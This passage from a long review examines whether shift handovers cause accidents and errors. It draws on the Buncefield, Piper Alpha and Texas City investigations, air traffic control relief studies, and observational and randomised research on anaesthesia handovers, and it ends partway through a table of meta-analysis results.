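The Buncefield supervisors had nearly 11 hours to notice that something was wrong. Large batches of unleaded petrol were arriving through two pipelines, and the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Wilkinson and Bell (2015), drawing on their work for the official investigation, explain in *The contribution of fatigue and shift-work to the Buncefield explosion* that the supervisors' understanding of the pipelines meant they expected neither tank to become full that night. They therefore did not expect to have to switch tanks and saw nothing strange in the lack of an alarm.

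Supervisors did not pass on at handover that the UKOP South line from Coryton refinery in Essex was feeding Tank 912. At several handovers, they instead passed on a mistaken understanding. The same two supervisors had been involved since 9 December. According to Wilkinson and Lardner, one supervisor handed over on the Saturday morning and took the watch back that evening, and the colleague in between was covering two jobs alone. A supervisor who had worked independently for only six weeks took part in one of the earlier handovers.

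The handover form made the error harder to catch. Three pipelines served the site, but the form covered only the Finaline, a smaller one that the supervisors controlled themselves. They recorded information about the other two ad hoc, if at all. They also recorded how things stood at the end of a shift but not what had happened during it. They tried to allow 15 minutes for each handover, although the company did not pay them for the time, but Wilkinson and Lardner put the usual length at about ten minutes.

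Even a careful supervisor would have struggled to reconstruct the missing information, because the control room had no direct flow readings from the two larger pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow through UKOP South rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. They had a single screen for the tank gauges, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

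Staff also lost track, over a much longer period, of how often the gauge on Tank 912 stuck. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes a contractor came to fix it. Supervisors logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they occurred. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) describes how the history had to be reconstructed after the explosion from shift logs, service reports and the gauge system's data.

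Each supervisor dealt with the faults that came up on his own shift, and nobody put them together to conclude that the gauge was unreliable. The COMAH Competent Authority blames this on the shift system, which encouraged quick fixes without any overview of what was going wrong. Even if every supervisor had reported the previous 12 hours perfectly at the seven o'clock handover, the pattern might still have escaped notice unless somebody read back through several weeks of faults.

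Fatigue was a problem here too. The depot had designed its rota for ten supervisors but had only eight, and at one point in the cycle they worked seven 12-hour shifts in a row. Wilkinson and Bell conclude that cumulative fatigue contributed significantly to the accident, but they do not regard it as the decisive cause.

### One cause among several

Cullen found that Piper Alpha's permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they had too little training and that nobody monitored it. Someone who blames the handover could reasonably reply that a suspended permit is, in this case, a handover, since one shift writes it for another to read. But if every failure to communicate counts as a handover failure, the theory fits any accident that involved poor communication. It would cover the confusion over storage tanks at Texas City, which arose between two people on the same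 shift. Wilkinson and Lardner themselves complain that companies concentrate on the change of shift and neglect communication within shifts and with management.

A better test is to imagine that the missing fact had been passed on. On Piper Alpha, operators who knew about the relief valve would have been very unlikely to try to start the pump, so if Cullen was right about the cause, there would have been no explosion. At Buncefield, a supervisor who knew that Tank 912 was filling from the faster line would have expected it to be nearly full before dawn, and might have become suspicious when no alarm sounded. This is less certain, because the supervisors were used to relying on the alarms. It is even less certain that the information would have helped at Texas City, because the board operator would still have trusted a faulty gauge.

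In all three cases, other measures would have worked at least as well as a better handover. At Piper Alpha, a lock on pump A's valves would have stopped the crew from starting the pump based on one permit. At Buncefield, a padlock would have kept the switch working, so it would have cut off the petrol whatever the supervisors believed. At Texas City, an accurate gauge that covered the whole tower would have shown the liquid rising for hours.

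The handover also explains very little of the death toll on Piper Alpha. The platform was designed to produce oil, and the company later added gas equipment next to the control room and beneath the accommodation. The walls between the modules could resist fire but not an explosion. The first blast broke through them and ruptured a pipe, which started an oil fire. At about 22:20, the heat burst a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform. At first, it released about 3 tonnes of gas every second, a hundred times as much as the entire leak that may have started the disaster.

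The fire pumps could have cooled the structure, but they were on manual control to protect divers from the suction. Smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching them. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, and some of it probably flowed back into the fire. Helicopters could not land in the smoke. At least 81 men died in the main accommodation block, where they had gone to wait for rescue. On a platform with a different layout and working fire pumps, the same lapse at the handover might have caused a much smaller accident.

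These other causes do not rule out the handover as a cause. Plants with several layers of protection usually have a major accident only when several of them fail together, so every cause will look partial. In all three cases, the incoming watch had no sign that anything was missing from the account they were given, and so no reason to ask about it. It was true that pump A at Piper Alpha was out of service for maintenance and that the night shift at Texas City had brought in some raffinate, but neither statement was the full account. At Buncefield, a supervisor could fill in the whole handover form without mentioning the pipeline involved in the accident.

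### What accident files leave out

At two shift changes a day from December 1976, Piper Alpha would have gone through roughly 8,500 before the explosion. This estimate assumes that the platform kept the same pattern all year round, and it counts each change of crew once, although several people handed over at the same time. It does not show that one handover in 8,500 leads to disaster, for two reasons.

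Piper Alpha is in the accident record because it exploded. If a hundred similar platforms had each gone through 8,500 shift changes and only one had suffered such a disaster, the rate would be one disaster in 850,000 handovers. Studying only the platform that exploded makes handovers look far more dangerous than they are.

The calculation also leaves out handovers that failed without causing harm. If pump B had kept running until the morning, the fitters could have put the relief valve back, and the night shift might never have learned it was missing. Staff on Piper Alpha said they sometimes came across work they had not known about. Important information may therefore have gone missing far more often than once in 8,500 handovers, with disaster following only when someone needed it.

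Accident files cannot even establish that a poor handover raises the risk, unless somebody knows how common poor handovers are on ordinary days. Let a be the share of accidents that follow a handover in which somebody left out something important. Let b be the share of all handovers with such an omission. The risk of an accident after one of these handovers, divided by the risk after a complete one, is

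[a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − b)/b]

Suppose that investigators find an omission before 80% of accidents, so that a = 0.8. Whether this implicates the omissions depends entirely on b. The figures below are invented.

| Share of all handovers with an important omission (b) | Risk after an omission, relative to a complete handover |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 times as high |
| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
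| 90% | Less than half |

If four-fifths of all handovers leave out something important, then four-fifths of accidents would follow an omission by chance alone. In the last row, omissions are rarer before accidents than on other days.

At Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed the tower's 19 start-ups in the five years before the explosion and found that most had departed from the written procedure. In the majority, operators had heated the tower beyond the set limit, and in nine the pressure had risen sharply. These departures were normal at the refinery, though someone who examined only the start-up of 23 March might have thought they set it apart. They may still have been dangerous, but they cannot explain why the explosion happened on that day. A similar review of the handovers before those start-ups would show whether a vague log entry was just as normal.

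Hindsight adds to the problem. On 6 July the operators on Piper Alpha had other things to report, including a leak on the methanol pump and the platform's recent switch to a different gas-processing method. An outgoing operator had to choose what to pass on without knowing that pump B would fail. The inquiry already knew that the relief valve mattered and could search the logs for it. A reader who didn't know the outcome might have found several other omissions in those logs that looked just as serious but had harmed no one.

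An inquiry can establish how a handover fails. Piper Alpha is enough to prove that a vital fact can be lost between shifts even when people talk to each other, keep logs and have a formal permit system, because the case is well documented. Engineers can act on this without knowing how often it happens, since it is easy to cross-reference two permits for the same pump.

The choice between long and short shifts does depend on the rate. In the formula kL/2 + h/L, h is the average loss per handover, including the thousands that go well. The three disasters are good evidence that h can be above zero in a process plant, but they don't show how large it is. They also can't show what would have happened without a handover. If the night lead operator at Texas City had stayed to finish the start-up, he would have known which equipment he had filled. But he would also have been at the end of a 12-hour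 night, after more than a month without a day off, and might have caused an accident himself.

The Board does cite a true rate for another hazard, start-ups. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of its operations in 1996 and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as during normal running. To calculate this, the company had to count the hours without incidents as well as the incidents. A researcher could do the same for handovers by comparing the incident rate in the hours just after each change of shift with the rate during the rest of the day. But plants change shifts at fixed times, so a rise in accidents after a handover at six in the morning might be due as much to the early start as to information the night shift failed to pass on.

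## The case that handovers can be made reliable: procedures in plants and air traffic control

Some psychologists and safety engineers accept that handovers fail, but think organisations can make them reliable by designing them as carefully as any other safety procedure. Much of their advice goes back to Ronny Lardner, an occupational psychologist who studied handovers in a process plant for a master's thesis in 1992. Wilkinson and Lardner report that later guidance for hospitals, aircraft maintenance and spacecraft control draws on that work, and that little original research has followed it.

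Adamson, Lardner and Miller write in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* that a listener has to build a picture of the plant from the speaker's words, and may build the wrong one without either of them noticing. They therefore treat misunderstanding as a normal part of conversation, whereas people tend to picture communication as a pipe that carries facts from speaker to listener. They recommend repeating information, ideally in both speech and writing, and getting feedback, in which the listener says what they have understood so that the speaker can correct it.

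### What a plant can change

Some fixes reduce reliance on the handover conversation. If the two permits for pump A on Piper Alpha had been cross-referenced, and the control room had displayed them by location, an operator who wanted to start the pump would have come across the relief valve job first, even if nobody had mentioned it at the handover.

HSE recommends that the outgoing and incoming operators talk face to face, share responsibility for the exchange, and use both speech and writing. Wilkinson and Lardner add that both operators should have the logs and displays in front of them. If they go through the control-room screens together, either may spot a mistaken assumption about the plant's state. The incoming operator should confirm the important points aloud. The outgoing operator should leave out trivia, because people stop paying attention to a log full of it.

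Wilkinson and Lardner want managers to set a minimum length for handovers and pay for any extra time. Managers can also close the control room to visitors, delay telephone calls and schedule important tasks away from the changeover. At one nuclear site, the individual handovers were followed by a 15-minute meeting around the control desks, where the incoming shift manager went over the work in progress and what to expect.

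Wilkinson and Lardner quote a review of aircraft maintenance by Alan Hobbs, who found that handovers work best when they cover problems, possible solutions and intentions as well as finished work. The Texas City log entry about packing the unit with raffinate recorded only what the night shift had done. The day shift would have had more information if the entry had also said what remained to be done and which valves were shut.

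### Which handovers need most care

HSE tells companies to identify their high-risk handovers in advance. Adamson and colleagues offer a theory of what makes them risky. Two operators who already share an accurate picture of the plant can manage with a few words, because each can guess what the other means. When their pictures differ, the same few words may mislead. Wilkinson and Lardner's list, adapted from HSE, has five entries:

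- **After a long absence.** The returning operator's picture is out of date, and the outgoing one has to cover weeks of events. Offshore crews often have two or three weeks off, and the people they replace are at their most tired. Wilkinson and Lardner have heard of crews relying on a quick chat in the heliport lounge.
- **Between experienced and inexperienced staff.** A veteran may leave out what seems obvious, and a newcomer may not know enough to ask about it.
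- **During a plant upset.** The plant changes while people are describing it, and they have less time to talk.
- **When maintenance spans the shift change.** Half-dismantled equipment can look ready to run. HSE says that most accidents caused by poor communication at handover involved planned maintenance.
- **When a safety system is overridden or out of service.** The incoming operator may count on an alarm or a valve that will not work, so there is less protection if the handover leaves something out.

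The Piper Alpha handover met the last two conditions, since the relief valve was both an unfinished job and a missing safety device. A list like this partly answers the problem of hindsight, because the outgoing operators could have known this handover needed extra care without foreseeing what would go wrong.

### Trials at two refineries

In 1994 and 1995, BP tried these ideas at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Nobody had blamed an incident there on a handover, but managers saw room for improvement. Adamson and colleagues first watched 15 handovers in one area, looking for good habits such as preparing beforehand, avoiding distractions, talking through the log and summarising at the end. No handover included every habit on their list. A fifth showed no sign of preparation, and only one person took notes. The handovers lasted 1 to 11 minutes. Yet all were face to face, the incoming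 operator took an active part in all but one, and the researchers saw no evidence of a misunderstanding.

Most of the old logs were ruled desk diaries in which operators wrote what had happened, with little about what should or might happen next and no specific reference to safety. The refinery replaced them with structured logs for about 55 posts, and the operators helped to design them. Every log had headings for safety, maintenance and technical problems, outstanding work, remarks and signatures. Logs for posts that needed them also had headings for matters such as plant conditions. Apprentices took a three-hour course in which they worked in threes, with one giving a handover, one receiving it and one observing.

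About three months after the new logs came in, the researchers interviewed 38 people, of whom 71% thought that operators kept better logs and 66% thought that handovers had improved. An earlier check of the pilot logs had found more entries about maintenance and technical problems. But Adamson and colleagues do not report watching a second set of handovers, so their evidence on how people talked to each other afterwards is opinion. Accident figures could not have shown an improvement either, because the refinery had no handover accidents to reduce.

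A later experiment, at a refinery in Durban, South Africa, did measure what the incoming operator had learned. In *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues put ten pairs of operators through two simulated emergencies. One operator dealt with a fault, shut down a distillation unit and handed over to the other, who restarted it. In the first emergency, they used the refinery's ordinary logbook, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second, they swapped roles and used a logbook with a detailed built-in checklist.

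| | Ordinary logbook | Checklist logbook |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the outgoing operator logged | 57% | 76% |
| Items that the incoming operator recalled after the handover | 42% | 51% |
| Later questions that the incoming operator answered correctly | 49% | 56% |
| Average length of the handover | 4 min 40 s | 5 min 24 s |

Only the improvement in the logs was statistically significant. Every pair used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Honeywell, which also made the logging software, led the research consortium that funded the study.

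Even with the checklist, the incoming operators could not recall about half of the important items moments after the briefing. The better logbook raised the share of items recorded by 19 percentage points but the share the reader remembered by only 9. Operators can look up the recorded items they don't remember only if they realise there is something to look up.

### How one controller relieves another

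Air traffic controllers follow a more exact procedure. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides it into four stages:

1. **Preview.** The incoming controller works through a checklist, reads the displays that show the status of equipment and procedures, and listens to the radio while the outgoing controller carries on working. The newcomer matches the aircraft to their flight information and then says that the briefing can begin.
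2. **Verbal briefing.** The outgoing controller explains anything abnormal that the displays do not show, then describes the traffic and whether each known aircraft is in radio contact. The incoming controller asks questions, and the outgoing controller must answer them completely.
3. **Transfer of responsibility.** The incoming controller states or otherwise signals that they have taken over. The outgoing controller releases the position and notes the time.
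4. **Review.** The incoming controller checks the information and the equipment. The outgoing controller goes back over the checklist, displays and notes, points out any omissions, and watches to see whether the newcomer needs help before signing off.

The preview adds an important step to the changeover that HSE describes. The incoming controller sees the traffic before hearing a colleague's account of it, and so may notice if the two don't match. The preview also keeps the briefing short, since nobody has to read out what is already on display. Both controllers share responsibility for a complete briefing, and the incoming one must settle any open questions before accepting the position.

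The FAA revised the procedure in response to several losses of communication with aircraft (*Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet*, 2011).

Handovers between British controllers were much less formal in the 1990s. *Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007) describes research by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, which had noticed a disproportionate number of errors soon after controllers took over. At its London centre in 1999, controllers followed no set process, and the average handover lasted 25 seconds. They believed they needed about two minutes to "get the picture", or fully understand the traffic, but video recordings showed that most senior controllers took more than three.

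In October 2000, NATS began a four-month trial of a handover checklist called PRAWNS. The letters stand for pressure, runways, airports or adjacent sectors, weather, non-standard information and strips, which carry each aircraft's flight details. The average handover grew to 45 seconds. Incoming controllers asked more questions, and outgoing ones left fewer incomplete plans behind. Serious incidents linked to handovers also became less common, although Fassert and Bezzina caution that the trial was too short to be sure of this. Portuguese safety specialists told them that incidents in the ten minutes after a handover had fallen dramatically over two years, and credited compulsory training. Fassert and Bezzina give no figures for this fall.

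### Two briefings that went wrong

Fassert and Bezzina summarise a case from Canada's Transportation Safety Board in which a controller told his supervisor after 45 minutes that he needed an immediate break. The supervisor called a second controller back early from his break. The first controller gave him a short briefing and left the room at once, without mentioning that one aircraft was flying at a level normally used by traffic in the opposite direction, which put it in conflict with another. The two aircraft came closer than the rules allowed. Every position had a handover checklist that included possible conflicts between aircraft, but neither controller used it or was in the habit of using it.

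In a Portuguese case where haste was not a factor, a controller took over a sector containing only two aircraft from his former instructor. The two chatted about football, and the incoming controller asked no questions. One aircraft changed course to avoid bad weather, and the other never climbed to the height the outgoing controller had cleared it for. Seconds after taking over, the incoming controller found them too close together and had to give an emergency instruction.

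Both controllers could see the aircraft on a screen, but the display did not show enough about their predecessors' plans.

### Counting errors after a relief

Because air traffic control centres record when each turn starts and ends, researchers can make the calculation that accident inquiries leave out. Controllers also relieve one another at all hours, so time of day confounds the comparison less than it would in a plant.

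For decades, American controllers made more errors in their first ten minutes at a position than in any later ten-minute period, usually by letting two aircraft get closer than the rules allow. The FAA repeatedly tried to improve the handover briefings, but the pattern remained. However, the first ten minutes could contain the most errors even if the risk were constant throughout a turn, because every turn includes them and many turns end within the hour.

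Bailey (2012) tested this in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, using 2006 records from six busy American centres. Controllers there worked 1,397,206 turns and made 290 errors. The rates below are the errors divided by the number of controllers still at work in each ten-minute interval, with some intervals combined.

| Minutes since taking over | Errors | Errors per 100,000 controllers, per ten minutes |
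|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 4.3 |
| 30–60 | 85 | 3.3 |
| 60–80 | 41 | 4.6 |
| 80–120 | 17 | 2.9 |

The early peak in errors almost disappears. Bailey suggests that risk may be greatest later in a turn, perhaps because of fatigue, but the later rates are based on few errors and show no steady rise. Bailey also gives the average risk as four errors per 100,000 turns, but that figure is for ten minutes. The average for a whole turn is about 21 errors per 100,000 turns, or one in 4,800.

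These records allow a rough estimate of h, the loss from each handover in the formula kL/2 + h/L. If the second ten minutes represent the ordinary risk, the first ten contain only four or five extra errors. (Bailey gets 14 by using rounded rates.) Each handover would then add about as much risk as one extra minute of normal work, though because of chance variation the true figure could be from zero to about five minutes.

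This figure may still be too low. Controllers tend to hand over when traffic is light, so they ought to make fewer errors just afterwards. A bad briefing can also cause an error much later in the turn. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) examined 1,965 errors from 2001 to 2004. The official investigators had listed the relief briefing as a cause of 455 of them, or 23%, and only about a fifth of those 455 occurred in the first ten minutes. If briefings caused the same share of the errors in 2006, each relief would cause as many errors as 14 minutes of normal work. But the investigators' summaries mention the briefing in only 74 of the 455 cases, so 23% may be too high.

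Bailey and colleagues found details of what went wrong with the briefing in just 37 cases. Of those in the first ten minutes, nine involved an incoming controller who failed to use information from the briefing, and five involved an incomplete briefing. A fuller checklist would not have helped in the nine cases, because the controller had already heard the information.

Some of these failures may be due to the time that incoming controllers need to form a mental picture of the traffic. Bailey and colleagues say that outgoing controllers usually stay to watch for less than 30 seconds, whereas the London recordings suggest that incoming controllers need more than three minutes. The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL advises the outgoing controller to remain available for a few minutes, particularly when the traffic is changing quickly (*Hand-over/take-over of operational positions*,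 2004). NATS found that a sector lost much of its continuity when the controller and the coordinator left at the same time, so staggering their reliefs helps.

### Why a plant is harder

A controller has to account for only a short turn. In Bailey's records, the average turn lasted 55 minutes, and about one in 30 ran beyond the two hours that Britain normally allows. A plant operator may have to account for 12 hours, and for jobs that began days earlier.

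A controller can also see most of the situation before accepting responsibility, whereas nobody in the Piper Alpha control room could see that the relief valve was missing. Mistakes in air traffic control tend to be short-lived, since an aircraft that one controller has misunderstood will soon leave the sector. At Buncefield, by contrast, the supervisors' mistaken belief about which pipeline fed which tank persisted for several shifts.

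Controllers also get more practice at handovers than plant operators, because they relieve one another far more often. Their low error rates after a relief are therefore good evidence that people can safely hand over a short watch when they can see most of its state, but much weaker evidence that they can safely hand over a refinery in the middle of maintenance.

### Guidance that people do not follow

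Sceptics can point out that good advice was available long before some of the worst failures. HSE published relevant guidance in 1989, 16 years before Buncefield. Yet Wilkinson and Lardner found that the depot had no proper procedure for changeovers, and that its supervisors had largely drawn up their own forms and passed on information by word of mouth when they were busy. Wilkinson and Lardner conclude that industry needs to apply the research and guidance it already has more than it needs new work. Even the nuclear site with the well-run meetings had not identified its high-risk handovers.

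If people skip a procedure when they are rushed, tired or among friends, it will fail when they most need it. Experience does not necessarily make people more likely to follow procedures. In London and Portugal, trainees and younger controllers accepted the new checklists more readily than their senior colleagues, some of whom felt they already knew what to pass on.

Defenders of procedures reply that organisations can also take steps to get staff to follow them. After the Canadian incident, the unit made its checklist compulsory. American centres record their relief briefings, and after an error investigators listen to the recording to check whether the controllers used the checklist. At Grangemouth, many staff thought that involving operators in designing the logs had been crucial to getting people to use them.

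More than a decade after the 2014 edition warned about relying on memory, the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, issued after August 2025, told controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the relief briefing. The FAA does not say why it added the rule, but it probably would not have needed to if every controller already did this.

Requiring a checklist to be displayed can make people more likely to read it, but cannot ensure that they think about it. Plants can avoid some of this difficulty by having less to hand over, for example when an operator finishes a repair before going home and so does not need to explain it.

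## Whether a change of watcher does harm or catches errors: the evidence from anaesthesia

Handover procedures aim to limit what is lost when one watcher replaces another. Some researchers think a change of watcher can also help, because the newcomer may notice a mistake that the outgoing person has stopped seeing. If so, reducing the number of handovers also removes some chances to catch mistakes.

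Anaesthesia is a good place to test whether a change of watcher does harm or catches errors. An anaesthetist watches over an unconscious patient throughout an operation, checking breathing and blood pressure and adjusting drugs and fluids. A colleague can take over at almost any point, and hospital records show which patients had a change of anaesthetist and how they fared afterwards.

### Why a newcomer might see more

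A fixation error is a failure to revise an explanation after new evidence contradicts it. An anaesthetist who blames a low oxygen reading on a loose sensor may keep adjusting the sensor while the patient's breathing tube is blocked. Others accept that something is wrong but consider every cause except the right one, or insist that nothing is wrong. The crew at Texas City, who kept responding to the rising pressure in the tower without looking for its cause, may have been fixated in this way.

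An incoming anaesthetist did not make the earlier decisions and has no need to defend them. The outgoing anaesthetist may also have got used to a blood pressure that fell slowly over an hour, whereas a newcomer sees only that it is low. But newcomers usually hear their predecessor's explanation before they have formed their own, and may simply adopt it. Cooper and Kamdar (2010), in *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, wonder whether the incoming anaesthetist should instead review a list and ask questions before the outgoing one reports. American air traffic controllers already do something similar by studying the traffic before the briefing.

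The newcomer also has to be new to the problem, and on 12-hour shifts this is often not the case because the same two people alternate. Offshore crews may work this way for two or three weeks at a time. Wilkinson and Lardner say this helps each pair keep a shared picture of the platform, but can also make them complacent and lead them into the same errors.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that anyone who meets an error for the first time has a 30% chance of spotting it. If four new people take over in turn, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If two people alternate and neither reconsiders what they have already accepted, only one of them sees the error for the first time during the four changes of watch, so the chance that it is missed is 70%. Using four new people would also create four chances to lose information. Still, a plant that changes hands twice a day between the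 same two people may get much less checking than one would expect from its roster.

### Errors found and errors caused

Jeffrey Cooper, a patient safety researcher at Harvard Medical School, led the first study to count both effects. It appeared in 1982, when hospitals still expected anaesthetists, like surgeons, to stay for the whole operation. Agarwala and Lane-Fall (2017), in *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, report that Cooper's team examined more than 1,000 critical incidents, mishaps that had harmed a patient or could have done so. In 96 of them, one anaesthetist relieved another. The relief led to the discovery of an error or another lapse in care in 28 of these incidents and helped to cause the incident in 10, while the other 58 fell into neither group.

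The hazards that someone taking over could catch included falling blood pressure and an empty vaporiser, the device that supplies anaesthetic gas. Cooper and Kamdar list errors that followed poor handovers, including a wrong drug or dose and a switch to a technique that was unsafe for the patient.

Relief therefore uncovered nearly three times as many problems as it caused, but this does not prove that it made patients safer. In earlier work, the same group had asked anaesthetists to recall incidents, and had cautioned that those reported were an unknown fraction of the total. Relying on memory probably biases the count in favour of relief, because an anaesthetist who finds an empty vaporiser is likely to remember it, but one who was never told about an earlier drug reaction may not trace the next one to the handover.

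Some of the 28 problems would also have been found without a newcomer. Relief did more good than harm only if more than 10 of the 28, or about 36%, would otherwise have become as serious as the 10 that relief caused. In early results from a second hospital, however, relief caused as many incidents as it uncovered. Cooper's group suspected that the two hospitals transferred responsibility differently. In 1989 Cooper concluded that relief was probably better than no relief, but probably worse if carried out unsafely.

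Agarwala and Lane-Fall classify the 1982 study as evidence about short breaks, after which the first anaesthetist returns. A break brings a second look at the patient without permanently removing the person who knows the case best. They cite a 2016 study in which Terekhov and colleagues examined more than 140,000 operations at an American hospital and found no link between the number of handovers and bad outcomes. Short breaks were associated with 6.7% lower odds of a bad outcome. This fits the argument that a second person catches errors, but a hospital with enough staff to offer breaks may also have more people to help in a crisis. Anaesthetists are also unlikely to take a break when the patient is in trouble, so the operations with breaks may have been those already going well.

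### 313,066 operations in Ontario

Much of the worry about handovers in the operating theatre comes from a 2018 study of health records in Ontario, Canada. It covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery between April 2009 and March 2015, all for types of operation expected to last at least two hours and require a night in hospital. The province pays replacement anaesthetists through a special billing code, which the researchers used to identify 5,941 patients (1.9%) whose first anaesthetist had handed over completely and not come back.

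Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. The two groups were very different, so the researchers adjusted for this. They estimated each patient's chance of a handover from recorded details, including age, illnesses, the type, urgency and length of the operation, the kind of hospital and the first anaesthetist's experience. They then weighted each patient by one divided by the estimated chance of what happened, whether that was a handover or not. If patients of a certain kind had a 10% chance of a handover, each one who had a handover counted as 10 people, and each one who did not counted as 1/0.9, or about 1.1. After weighting, the two groups had nearly the same mix of patients.

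| Within 30 days, after weighting | No handover | Complete handover | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, readmission or major complication | 29.1% | 35.9% | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) |
| Death | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.0) |
| Major complication | 23.3% | 29.0% | 5.8 (3.6 to 7.9) |
| Readmission | 6.9% | 8.1% | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) |

If the handovers caused the difference, about one in 15 patients who had a handover was harmed by it. The researchers advised hospitals to avoid unnecessary handovers but accepted that replacing a tired anaesthetist might be reasonable.

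### Difficult operations change hands more often

Longer operations are more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift and are also more dangerous for the patient. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, an American study, gives length of surgery as an example of a factor that can distort comparisons between operations with and without a handover. In Ontario, operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, against 199 for the rest. They were also more often urgent (42% against 28%) or brain surgery (17% against 6.5%).

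An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100,000 patients have operations, 90,000 of them straightforward and 10,000 difficult. Handovers happen in 1% of the straightforward operations and 10% of the difficult ones, and have no effect on the patients.

| | Patients with a handover | Of whom, bad outcome | Patients without a handover | Of whom, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
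| Straightforward | 900 | 234 (26%) | 89,100 | 23,166 (26%) |
| Difficult | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) |
| All | 1,900 | 834 (44%) | 98,100 | 28,566 (29%) |

The bottom row reproduces Ontario's unadjusted figures, although the handovers in the example are harmless. Weighting would remove the example's whole gap if the records showed which operations were difficult. In the real data, weighting cut the gap by about half, from 14.1 points to 6.8.

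The remaining half could be harm from handovers, or it could be due to unrecorded differences in difficulty. The records included how long each operation lasted but not how long the surgeon had expected it to take. An operation planned for three hours that lasts five has probably gone badly, and it is also more likely to run past the end of somebody's shift than one planned for five hours. Adjusting for length doesn't distinguish between the two, because both last five hours.

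The pattern of complications gives this explanation some support. After weighting, serious bleeding was about twice as common in patients with a handover (4.7% against 2.2%), and unplanned returns to the operating theatre were more than twice as common (3.1% against 1.3%). An anaesthetist's mistakes can contribute to both, but so can a difficult operation.

In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, Sun and colleagues studied 102,156 heart operations in Ontario. Handovers occurred in 1.9% of them and were associated with a 50% higher risk of death within 30 days. Hannan and colleagues found only 16% higher odds of death in New York, where 8.5% of heart surgery patients had a handover. Reuters Health's *Anesthesiology handover during cardiac surgery associated with increased mortality* quotes an editorial by Glance and colleagues, who suggest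 that handovers may do less harm where they are routine. Practice may well help, but where handovers are rare, they are also more likely to be a sign that something unusual has happened.

### The German trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning handovers at random. *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) reports the HandiCAP trial, which ran in 12 German hospitals from June 2019 to June 2021. It enrolled 1,817 patients with severe illnesses due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours. Half were assigned to a complete handover and half to no handover, and 1,772 completed the trial. The handover typically came 144 minutes after the start of the anaesthetic.

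The main outcome combined death, readmission and serious complications within 30 days, much as in Ontario. It occurred in 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group. The difference was 2.5 percentage points in favour of handovers, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points better to 1.9 points worse. Nineteen patients died in the handover group and 30 in the other, a difference that could also be due to chance. Serious complications affected 22% of both groups.

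The trial therefore found no significant difference, and its result conflicts with the Ontario result. Even the low end of the Ontario estimate, an increase of 4.5 points, lies well outside the trial's confidence interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Confounding is the most likely reason, since patients in the German trial did not get a new anaesthetist just because the operation had run late.

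The two studies also looked at different kinds of handover. In Canada, one doctor usually looks after one patient, so after a complete handover the anaesthetist who knew the case has gone. In the German hospitals, a senior anaesthetist supervised the doctors in three or four operating theatres, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, who led the trial. The supervisor presumably remained responsible when the doctor in the room changed. ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesia and intensive care, reports that the doctor in the room did not know whether a patient was in the study, but the supervisor had to know in order to arrange the handover. Supervisors could therefore have watched those patients more closely.

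None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol. The researchers told staff what information to pass on, though not how, and this may have made these handovers somewhat better than ordinary ones. The trial also excluded operations at night and at weekends, when staff may be more tired and stressed. It therefore cannot show what happens when an exhausted anaesthetist hurriedly hands over to an unprepared colleague and goes home, leaving nobody in the room who knows the patient's history.

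The trial also had little chance of showing a benefit from relief. The typical anaesthetic lasted about four and a half hours, so most anaesthetists who stayed to the end were not close to exhaustion from that operation alone. A handover loses information but also brings in a fresh watcher. A result near zero could mean that these opposing effects are both small, or that they are larger and cancel out.

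### A million patients and a doubtful average

In *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (June 2026), Zou, Chen and Zhang pooled HandiCAP with 13 earlier studies of patient records, covering more than a million patients in all. They concluded that handovers are generally associated with more deaths and complications. Their headline figure, from eight studies, is a 44% higher risk of the combined outcome, but the adjusted results they list for those studies are mostly much lower. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means more bad outcomes after a handover. The Ontario figure is a risk ratio taken from the original study, and the others are odds ratios.

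| Operations studied | Patients | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel surgery, United States | 927 | 1.44 (1.09 to 1.91) |
| Major surgery, Ontario | 313,066 | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| Non-cardiac surgery, United States | 121,077 | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.12) |
| Non-cardiac surgery, Cleveland Clinic | 135,810 | 1.08 for each handover (1.05 to 1.10) |
| Inpatient surgery, United States | 12,111 | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) |
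| Inpatient surgery, United States (Terekhov) | 140,754 | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Children's surgery, United States | 78,321 | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| HandiCAP trial, Germany | 1,772 | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |

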